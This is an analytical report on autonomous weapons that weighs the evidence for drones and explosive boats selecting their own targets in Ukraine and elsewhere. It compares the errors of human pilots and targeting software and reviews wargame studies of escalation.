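In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, described a test of fully autonomous drones around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine that both armies were fighting over. Ten small quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software was supposed to find and attack any target within a set area, according to InternetUA's *Ukraine held a test in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody approved the individual strikes. Pilots later sent their own drones to check and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The team inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

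If Kokhanovskyy is right, this is a clearer case of autonomous killing than Libya, because he says which mode the drones were in. But he is a single source from a company that sells drones, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. He also infers that the drones in the test caused the deaths. Chasiv Yar was one of the most dangerous places on the front in the summer of 2024, and a shell or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers before the test. To connect the bodies to the test, the team would need footage of the strikes, or at least images of the place shortly before them.

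Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and make the important decisions themselves. A single trial does not contradict him, since an army can test a weapon without fielding it. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of terminal guidance, unless the prohibition covers only the choice of target.

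Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, spoke about more recent tests in a *New York Times* interview (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). According to Meduza, he said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, no one had reported any deaths from those tests. Fedorov is a better source than a manufacturer for what the armed forces were doing, but he is a prominent advocate of replacing soldiers with robots, and his statement leaves open what the systems attacked and how often they chose correctly.

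### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Russia's attack on a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, is the best-documented case so far. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May. On 1 July, BlackSeaNews' *Molniya drones have begun attacking without a control antenna* (2026) reported that a Molniya drone had struck a target in Ukraine although it had no antenna for a pilot's signals. The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane. The report relied on photographs from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash". Two days later, according to Kostenko's *Russia is using autonomous Molniya drones with AI en masse in Zaporizhzhia* (2026), Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

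On Monday 6 July a group of about six drones attacked the city. Russian operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular fuel station, according to the Ukrainian experts and military officials who spoke to Kramer. Once it was close, its software was supposed to find the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station, crashed into a wall and exploded.

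The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, along with Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia hits a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, with dead and wounded* (2026), published the same day, gave a first count of two dead and nine wounded, but all later accounts give three dead.

Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in other trials in the city, and also at military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia picked these targets. Whoever is legally responsible for the deaths, people had decided to send the drone to a fuel station in a city before its software selected anything.

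### What the wreckage can prove

A Ukrainian forensic team, military officials and drone experts examined debris from the 6 July attack and from other Molniyas that had hit the city. Some of the others had not exploded and were largely intact. Officials showed two of these to *New York Times* reporters, who photographed the small commercial computer inside each and sent the pictures to Nvidia, the American chip company. Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers. It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely.

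There is good evidence that nobody was piloting the drone. The investigators found cameras but no antennas, and none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would not need an antenna, but investigators would expect to find traces of the cable. However, a basic Shahed-136 also flies without a pilot, and only to preset coordinates. The missing antennas therefore rule out radio control, but they do not show that the drone selected a target.

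The computer makes the evidence for autonomy slightly stronger, because a drone that only flies to coordinates does not need that much processing power, though it might use the computer for navigation alone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) recounts that Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same computer model in a new Russian cruise missile in August. Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was but could not know what software the Russians had put on it.

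The case for autonomous target selection therefore depends mostly on what the investigators read from the computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. According to the officials, it held images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course by recognising landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. A list of targets is hard to explain if the drone was only navigating. But the public has only the officials' description of the code, and the officials belong to one side in the war.

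The published photographs do not close this gap, because they come from the two drones that Ukraine showed to reporters. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The fatal drone was quite possibly of the same type and carried the same software, as the investigators say. An independent laboratory could test part of their account by running the recovered software on images of the fuel station and checking whether it marks the tanks.

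Even that would not establish what happened in the last seconds of the flight. The software may have recognised a propane tank and steered towards it, hitting the building in the way. Or the drone may have hit the wall on its way to the station, before it had selected a target. The public record does not show which happened. In either case, neither a person nor a machine chose the wall or the people beside it as a target. The strike is strong evidence that Russia sent a weapon with no pilot into a city, fairly good evidence that the weapon could select its own aiming point, and weak evidence that it had done so before it exploded.

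The drone is also difficult to classify. The Russians who programmed it had chosen a fixed place, perhaps from a map or satellite image, and left the software to pick an object there. The software had a much narrower choice than that of a weapon searching several square kilometres for trucks. Under the Pentagon's definition, the fuel station was arguably a target the operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording, the drone seems autonomous if a match between its camera image and a general profile of a propane tank triggered the final attack.

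Bondar told Kramer that this attack would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system caused civilian deaths, and that the Nvidia computer was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Ruberry (2026) went beyond these careful statements in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writing that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. If "without a human in the loop" means that nobody was in control during the flight, that can't be right, because Shaheds had been killing people that way for years.

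Accounts also differ on how often Russia uses such drones. Three days before the strike, Beskrestnov spoke of mass use, while Kramer described the system in August as experimental. Both could be right, because an army can test an unfinished weapon by launching it in large numbers, and Meduza reports that the drones came in waves. But nobody has published a count of the autonomous Molniyas, or of how many found the targets they were programmed to detect.

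### A Swedish test with a human-drawn map

Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone picked its own target and struck it in a test in September 2026. The drone relied on a map people had drawn, so the software made its choice within an area they had set.

It is much easier to establish what a weapon did in a test than in a war. Test organisers know what is on the range, can record what the software marks, and can inspect the drone's data afterwards. They can therefore show that the software selected a target, whereas investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to infer this from a wreck. A successful strike on a range is good evidence that a machine can select a target, but it doesn't show how often the same machine would choose wrongly in a town full of vehicles that nobody had placed there for a test.

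People set geographical limits in both cases, and the Russian limit was if anything the tighter, assuming the drone's instructions really confined it to one fuel station. It protected nobody, partly because the Russians had drawn it around a place that civilians use and because the drone crashed before it got there. Anyone who sets such a limit has to know what is inside it and be confident that the weapon can reach it safely, and both are easy to arrange on a test range.

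### Explosive boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine's explosive boats have done more damage than any others, and people have steered them. Ukraine first used them in a major attack on Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in October 2022. In July 2023 they damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea, and in early 2024 they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. Together with missile attacks, the boats pushed Russia into moving its most valuable warships east to Novorossiysk, as Ozberk (2026), in *The first USV duel*, recounts. ("USV" stands for uncrewed surface vessel.)

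Several things indicate that people chose these targets. Ukrainian operators have described steering the boats from screens, and the security services have published video that the boats sent back as they closed on a ship. The video alone is not conclusive, since it would look much the same if an operator had marked the ship and the boat had steered itself for the last few seconds.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a failed Ukrainian attack in September 2022, when explosive boats lost their Starlink satellite connection near Crimea and washed ashore without exploding. Boats that could find and attack warships by themselves would not have needed the connection. That was in the first months of the programme, and later boats may be more automated. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service presented a new version of its Sea Baby boat with AI that helps to distinguish friend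 from foe. If the software only advises an operator, the operator still selects the target.

Russia has used the same kind of weapon against Ukraine. In August 2025 its defence ministry announced that a sea drone had sunk the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* near the mouth of the Danube. As with Ukraine's attacks, there is no public evidence that the boat selected its target autonomously.

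### Boats in the Red Sea and the Gulf

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, used an explosive boat before Ukraine did. In January 2017 one struck the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* and killed two sailors. Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan, the commander of American naval forces in the region, said soon afterwards that the boat had been uncrewed and remotely controlled, and that Iran had probably supplied the technology. Early reports had described a suicide attack. In June 2024 an uncrewed Houthi boat hit the *Tutor*, a cargo ship in the Red Sea. One crew member died, and the ship later sank.

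A boat cannot reliably hit a moving ship by travelling to coordinates entered hours earlier, so either an operator was steering the boat towards the *Tutor* or it had some form of automatic guidance. Donegan's statement is evidence of remote control in 2017, but not of how the Houthis guided a boat seven years later. Neither the Houthis nor Iran has disclosed how automated their explosive boats are.

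The United States used explosive boats in combat for the first time on 12 July 2026, when three of them hit Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. The boats were Corsairs, which the American company Saronic markets as autonomous vessels. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the boats had struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility. It called them "one-way attack surface drones".

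People evidently chose this target, because the command had planned an attack on it. The command has not disclosed how the boats got there or whether anyone steered them at the end. A building on a quay does not move, so a boat could reach it under remote control, by following a route its crew had programmed, or by using terminal guidance. *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the boats in the command's 25-second video as "independently approaching" the base. The phrase is D'Urso's own and may mean only that the three boats travelled separately.

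Part of the video comes from a camera on one of the Corsairs during its final approach. Since the boat was destroyed in the attack, it presumably sent the footage before impact. This suggests it had a working link, so someone could perhaps have watched the approach and even stopped it. But a link that carries video back does not necessarily carry commands to the boat, and an operator who has a link may choose only to watch. Saronic's marketing does not settle the question either, because a vessel that can navigate by itself may still leave every decision about targets to a person.

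On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced what appears to have been the first fight between two uncrewed boats. The navy said its boat detected a Russian one in the Black Sea and sank it with a heavy machine gun. The footage also comes from Ukraine. The Ukrainian boat fired a gun and could return to base, so it was not an explosive boat.

Ozberk writes that the boat detected and destroyed its opponent, but people often describe a piloted drone's actions in the same way. The machine gun was on a remote weapon station, which a person normally aims and fires from elsewhere. Some stations can also track targets automatically, and the navy has not disclosed who or what gave this one the command to fire. Although no one was aboard either boat, a person could have been controlling each one remotely.

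### What is common, rare and unproven

In most attacks whose targeting is public, a person chose the target. Sometimes the operator steers the weapon all the way, and sometimes terminal guidance takes over for the final approach, which has become common in Ukraine because it works when the control link fails. Long-range attack drones such as the basic Shahed add thousands of strikes a month. A person chooses the location to strike, but nobody controls the drone during the flight. For explosive boats, the evidence best supports remote control, although much about the Houthi, Iranian and American cases has not been disclosed.

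Autonomous target selection appears to be rare. Both sides in Ukraine have tested it, and in the Zaporizhzhia case people probably chose a place and let the software choose an object within it. Russia may be doing this more often than outsiders know. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Much of what the public knows about the V2U, as with the Molniya, comes from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage.

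No public evidence proves that a loitering munition has searched a wide area, selected a person or vehicle that nobody had picked out, and killed someone as a result. Kokhanovskyy's account is the most direct claim that this has happened, but it is uncorroborated. There is even less evidence that an explosive boat has chosen which ship to attack. Such attacks may have happened without public proof, because these weapons destroy most of the evidence and governments have little reason to publish the rest. Ukraine could read the Molniya's software only because the Russians had left it unencrypted, a mistake they can easily correct.

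## Do autonomous weapons make different mistakes from human pilots?

Pilots and software both attack the wrong people, but usually for different reasons. A pilot may be exhausted or frightened, see what she expects to see, or want to kill civilians. Software has no desire to kill civilians, but it can mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and every weapon running the same software can make the same mistake. Nobody has shown which would kill more civilians under the same conditions. The best evidence comes from piloted drones, strikes in which AI helped people find targets, and tests.

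### How pilots go wrong

A pilot on her ninth mission of the day will miss things she would have noticed on her first. Enemy drones may be searching for her position, which gives her a reason to strike quickly and move. If jamming breaks up the video, she may have to judge from a frozen image whether a van has a red cross on its side.

A human pilot can also misread a clear picture, even with plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, American personnel used drones to follow a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing to bomb the airport. They mistook water containers in his car for explosives and fired a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The Americans had suspected him from the start, and his ordinary errands seemed to confirm their suspicion.

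Mistakes like these vary from one pilot to the next. A rested pilot may spot the child's bicycle that a tired colleague missed. But pilots share intelligence and orders, and if they are ordered to treat every car on a road as hostile, rest and better cameras will not protect the people in them.

### Piloted attacks on civilians around Kherson

Pilots have also attacked civilians on purpose. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone pilots had systematically attacked civilians since July 2024 in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro from Russian forces. The pilots mostly flew modified commercial drones that dropped explosives and could return to base, and occasionally one-way drones that exploded on impact. Both kinds carried cameras, so a pilot could follow someone and choose when to attack.

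The Commission interviewed 91 people, including victims, witnesses and medical staff. It examined more than 300 public videos of attacks, worked out where 124 of them had taken place, and read over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram. It also identified and interviewed people in the videos, so it could compare victims' accounts with the attackers' footage. A 33-year-old man described how a drone followed him along a street in January 2025. He hid under a tree, and the drone stopped above him. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which badly injured his leg. A Russian Telegram channel posted the video of the attack.

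Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. For its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025), the Commission interviewed another 226 people and located 247 videos. It found the same pattern of attacks over a wider area, along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro river and the nearby coast. Local authorities there reported over 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. The Commission described the weapons as "remotely piloted" and concluded that the attacks were war crimes and, as part of a coordinated policy, crimes against humanity.

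The casualty figures come from Ukrainian officials, and Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. The Commission could not verify Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians. The videos cannot show how often Russian pilots held back, because channels linked to their units chose what to post. But there is strong evidence that the pilots knew whom they were attacking. Most attacks took place in daylight, and in some the pilot waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive.

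Short-range drones have continued to kill and injure civilians since then. UN monitors attributed 562 civilian casualties in Ukraine to them in September 2026, according to EconoTimes's *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026).

Having a person in control therefore does not guarantee restraint, but software would not necessarily have spared the people of Kherson either. The Telegram channels announced that "any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target", and a commander who believed that could give an autonomous weapon the same instruction. Using the weapon could remove a pilot's malice from the attack, but not the commander's, and it would also remove any chance that a pilot would refuse. Cyclists and ambulance crews would have been safer if the commander had restricted the weapon to tanks, though its errors could still have harmed them.

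Without a video link, it would also have been harder to prove what happened, because the Commission relied heavily on the drones' own footage.

### How software goes wrong

The simplest error is misclassification, in which a civilian object fits the target profile. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024), a SIPRI study, cites an ICRC warning that cars or buses could trigger a weapon programmed to attack military vehicles. A person can make this mistake too, but can also use information that the profile leaves out. For example, someone who knows that the school bus passes at eight will probably recognise it through fog.

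Software often does worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. Suppose engineers trained it on summer photographs of army trucks and farm lorries. In January, a farm lorry is covered in snow and has a tarpaulin over an odd-shaped load. The software may still score it as a near-certain army truck, because a high score does not mean that the training data included anything similar. The lorry might also confuse a pilot, but she is more likely to notice her confusion and look again.

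Enemies can also try to deceive the weapon. Armies have long used dummy tanks to mislead human pilots, and some of these would mislead software too. Changes too slight for a person to notice can also make image-recognition software misidentify an object. This could endanger uninvolved people near the front, since a munition that fails to recognize the real tank may strike something else that it identifies as one.

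The most distinctive problem is that weapons running the same software share its faults. If an army buys 500 munitions with software that mistakes a certain make of milk tanker for a fuel truck, all 500 will make that mistake. Engineers can correct them all with one update, which is much easier than retraining 500 pilots. But they have to learn of the fault first, which is hard if the weapons send back no video.

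Machine learning can make such faults harder to predict. In January 2024 SIPRI asked military lawyers, policy advisers and other experts to assess imaginary loitering munitions. In one scenario, a machine-learning update raised an anti-tank weapon's accuracy from 85% to 95% but made its behaviour less predictable. About half of the experts would have ruled out the updated weapon despite its higher accuracy. The others thought strict limits on time and area could make up for the unpredictability. Nearly everyone objected to a weapon that would keep learning after launch, because its users could not know how it would behave when it found a target.

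The exercise measured expert opinion and did not test any weapons. It still raises the practical question of whether a commander should prefer a weapon that makes more mistakes of a known kind to one that makes fewer mistakes nobody can foresee. The first seems better if the commander can keep the known causes of error out of the area. Knowing that milk tankers cause errors, for example, does not help much if the road is open to everyone.

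### A hypothetical search among 205 vehicles

Even very good software can produce many false alarms if most of the vehicles it examines are civilian. Take a hypothetical area with 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. A munition's software examines each vehicle once. It flags 90% of the military vehicles as targets, and 1% of the civilian ones. On average, it will flag:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 military vehicles

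200 × 0.01 = 2 civilian vehicles

About 31% of the software's flags (2 in every 6.5) are false. The software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly, but they outnumber military vehicles 40 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms.

Now suppose the military vehicles left before the munition arrived, so no lawful target remains and every flag will be false. If errors are independent, the chance that the software correctly ignores all 200 civilian vehicles is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore about 87%, and a munition that attacks the first match would probably attack a civilian vehicle.

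The results are much better if the software flags only 0.1% of civilian vehicles. On average, a search then produces 0.2 false flags and 4.5 correct ones, so about 4% of the flags are false. If the military vehicles are gone, the chance that a search produces at least one false flag is still 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%.

These percentages assume that errors on different vehicles are independent, which is often untrue. The 1% rate might be an average of 99 clear days with no false flags and one snowy day when the software flags every vehicle. The software would still average two false flags per search, but the chance of a search producing any false flag would be 1% instead of 87%, and on the snowy day all 200 civilian vehicles would be at risk.

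The errors might instead all come from two dairy vans that the software wrongly flags every time they are on the road. The average would still be two, so a commander given only the average from a test could not tell which of these weapons the army had bought.

Shared errors also make one machine less useful for checking another. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, and the munition attacked only vehicles that both checks flagged, there would be on average 4.05 correct flags and 0.02 false ones, so only about 0.5% of flags would be false. But a second munition with the same software would flag the same dairy vans. A different type of sensor would be more useful, as would a person who can see the dairy's name on the side, provided she does not simply accept the first machine's classification.

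A pilot who mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones will also misidentify about two if she looks at 200. But if someone tells her that the enemy column has left, she can demand much better evidence before she attacks, or return to base. Software usually applies the threshold its programmers set, however unlikely it has become that a target is still there. If the weapon has no communications link, nobody can send it new information after launch.

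The example also shows why a single figure for accuracy means little. Software that labelled every vehicle in the area civilian would be right 200 times out of 205, an accuracy of about 98%, but would never find a target. Many of the experts in SIPRI's exercise thought 85% accuracy was too low in any setting, while others would have accepted it if the weapon simply hit the ground whenever it failed. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon with 50% accuracy or less would probably be indiscriminate everywhere.

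If 85% meant that the software was wrong about 15% of both military and civilian vehicles, it would on average flag 30 civilian vehicles and 4.25 military ones as military in the hypothetical area, so about 88% of its flags would be wrong. At 95% accuracy, about 68% would be wrong. In a desert with no civilian vehicles, neither version could flag one by mistake. Bruun's scenario specified 85% for open country and clear weather, so the software might not reach even that accuracy in a village.

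### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The United States has made one of the most detailed official arguments that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), its working paper for the CCW talks, describes five ways they might do so. A weapon could disable itself once it no longer had a military purpose. AI could search hours of drone video for civilians whom a commander would otherwise miss, and software could estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes instead of days. Automatic targeting could allow armies to use fewer and smaller explosives. Soldiers who could send a robot ahead would less often have to shoot back in a hurry.

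Several of these benefits do not require a weapon to select its own target. A piloted munition can have a timer that disables it, and AI can point out a school to a commander, who then decides. The paper's main historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The example shows the value of precision, but people had chosen the target. If software mistakes a grain merchant's lorry for an army truck, greater precision makes the weapon more likely to kill the merchant.

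The paper's more relevant example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions that use sensors to find armoured vehicles. The United States compares it with a bomb that scatters unguided explosives over the same ground, and in that comparison the sensors probably protect civilians. The case for autonomy depends heavily on what an army would otherwise do. If jamming has grounded its piloted drones and it would otherwise shell a village, a small munition that searches for tanks might kill fewer people. But the munition might kill more people if the army would otherwise wait for a pilot with a fibre-optic drone or call off the attack.

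Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a machine could behave more ethically in battle than people do, and would be worth developing even if imperfect. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) reported his view alongside a finding by the US Army's medical command that troops who were stressed, angry or grieving, or who had handled the dead, were more likely to admit mistreating civilians.

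A machine does not take revenge on a village for a friend's death, as a soldier might. It can also be put at more risk than a soldier might accept to protect civilians. If someone reaches into a coat, a robot can wait to see whether he takes out a gun or a telephone, while a soldier has to consider her own life. IEEE Spectrum lists other advantages, including that robots could combine information from many sources and might record abuses by the soldiers around them.

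These arguments are strongest when the weapon is compared with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. The pilot of a loitering munition already works at some distance from the people she is watching, and she can survive the loss of the weapon. She is not always safe, but she has much of the physical protection that Arkin wants a robot to provide. The Kherson pilots also had this protection, and they used it to pursue people.

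Arkin's own example also requires a lot of the software. A robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire, then attacks another tank in a more remote place. The software must detect the mourners, classify them as civilians and predict that a strike on the first tank would harm them. A loitering munition that identifies a tank by its shape may do none of this.

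The experts in SIPRI's exercise were sceptical that software could make such judgements about people. One hypothetical weapon would treat civilians as having joined the fighting if they carried a weapon and stood in an "offensive posture". All the experts rejected it, and many doubted that anyone could turn such a judgement into sensor data. A shepherd with a rifle on his shoulder might well fit the description. Better sensors and software could weaken this objection. Arkin's claim is about what machines could eventually do, so doubts about today's designs do not refute it. But the claim gives a commander no reason to trust a munition that has not been shown to do those things.

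In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States described the aim as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Machines that did so would help a commander who wanted to destroy an army truck and might otherwise hit a bus, but they would not have prevented the harm in Kherson, which resulted from the attackers' intentions.

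### What happened when AI helped to find targets

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare piloted and autonomous attacks on similar targets, in similar weather, with similar numbers of civilians nearby and under the same orders. They would have to include missions on which the weapon attacked nothing, and count the lawful targets it missed as well as the civilians it hit. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Ukraine's experience does not provide the comparison either, because the best-known figures for terminal guidance estimate how many drones reached their targets, not whether those were the right targets.

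The closest evidence concerns people who used AI to find targets. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses software to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. The American paper of 2018 presented it as a way to make commanders more aware of civilians, but in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. He wrote the article for The Intercept with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and drew on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson.

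Project Maven reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017. In the two years before that, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes that killed at least 25 civilians. In the two years afterwards, it recorded 153 that killed at least 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes with reports of civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

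Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in the average to 0.52. AI may have contributed to both increases by helping the military find more people to attack and leading it to attack on weaker evidence. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes there. Maven's integration lead also described the country as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, as Shabibi reports in *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the investigation.

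The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures do weaken any confident claim that AI had made American strikes in Somalia safer for civilians.

One strike in Syria shows how an error can begin with a correct detection. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

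Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is accurate, a person then made the fatal mistake of treating it as hostile. Without Maven, people might not have noticed the men at all. Software that finds more vehicles gives people more chances to misjudge one as hostile, even if every detection is correct.

### Collisions in US Navy boat tests

For boats, the public evidence about machine error comes mainly from test accidents that did not involve choosing targets. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2025). The boats came from rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone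 Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision.

A few weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another autonomous BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical treatment.

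The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error. The problems included communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the accidents, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The explanation is plausible because a boat often combines an engine, controls and software from different suppliers, and parts that work individually can still make the boat do something nobody intended.

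An explosive boat with perfect target recognition could still stall and drift, ram a friendly vessel, or accelerate while a crew was towing it into position. With explosive on board, any of these accidents could kill people. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia killed people by hitting something on the way to its target. A test that measures only how well a weapon distinguishes warships from merchant ships would miss such failures.

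Two accidents do not show that autonomous boats are less safe than crewed boats. Comparing their safety would require knowing how many hours each kind had spent at sea, and in what conditions. Human crews have had far worse collisions. In 2017 two American destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors.

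## Do these weapons make escalation and deniable attacks more likely?

An uncrewed explosive boat lets a government attack an enemy harbour without risking sailors' lives or leaving prisoners who could reveal who sent them. This is true whether the boat is remotely piloted or autonomous. If software also chooses the target, the weapon may start a fight that no leader ordered, or respond to an enemy's move before anyone can intervene. Real events provide some evidence about the risks of uncrewed attacks, but almost all the evidence about letting software choose targets comes from wargames, models and analogies.

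### Fighting without risking a crew

Leaders who expect their own soldiers to die have a reason to hesitate before using force. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research institute, modelled a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing the economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. These effects are uncertain, and each would give America's rivals only a marginal incentive to attack. Cheap piloted weapons could have much the same effects, although autonomy might improve the chances of success where jamming is heavy.

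The dissertation also examined Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Using robotic technology made no significant difference to support, and moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that the public will tolerate a war because machines fight it. But American or Chinese opinion may differ, and leaders may value their crews for reasons besides public opinion, such as the years it takes to train them.

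### When losing a machine provokes less

Having no crew can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iran, then called off the attack. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through simulated crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and he found that losing a drone helped limit escalation. Because he varied what the players lost, his result is better evidence than a single president's explanation. His drones were remotely piloted, however, so the study didn't test how removing human decision-making affects escalation.

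Iran may also have been more willing to shoot because nobody was aboard. Sinking a crewed patrol ship will kill sailors and probably bring retaliation, so attackers have less reason to hold back against an uncrewed one. Uncrewed craft could therefore make small attacks more common but each one less likely to lead to war.

This restraint applies less to loitering munitions and explosive boats than to surveillance drones, because these weapons often attack people. When two uncrewed boats fought in the Black Sea in September 2026, the losing side lost only a boat. But if an explosive boat hits a frigate, sailors may die, and their government has as much reason to retaliate as if a submarine had fired a torpedo.

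### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early wargame about AI and autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had fielded such systems in large numbers. Fukuda (2020) recounts the game's moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, which had little effect. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched. Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not understand the purpose of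 this, and the blockade failed.

China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the two allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

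RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act provokes a stronger response than expected. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Chinese side may have seen an uncrewed ship and aircraft as low-risk targets, but its opponents treated the losses as unacceptable. The sinking of the submarine came after several rounds of provocation, so it does not look like a machine's split-second reaction.

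RAND also considered who makes the decisions and who is exposed to attack. It judged escalation less likely when people decide and mostly machines are exposed, and extremely likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement, but they left the initiative to China. This complicates the case for keeping people in charge, because a commander who is losing the initiative has a reason to delegate more decisions to machines.

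Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. In a real crisis, this would probably work only if the side making the change announced it, since an enemy cannot see a software setting.

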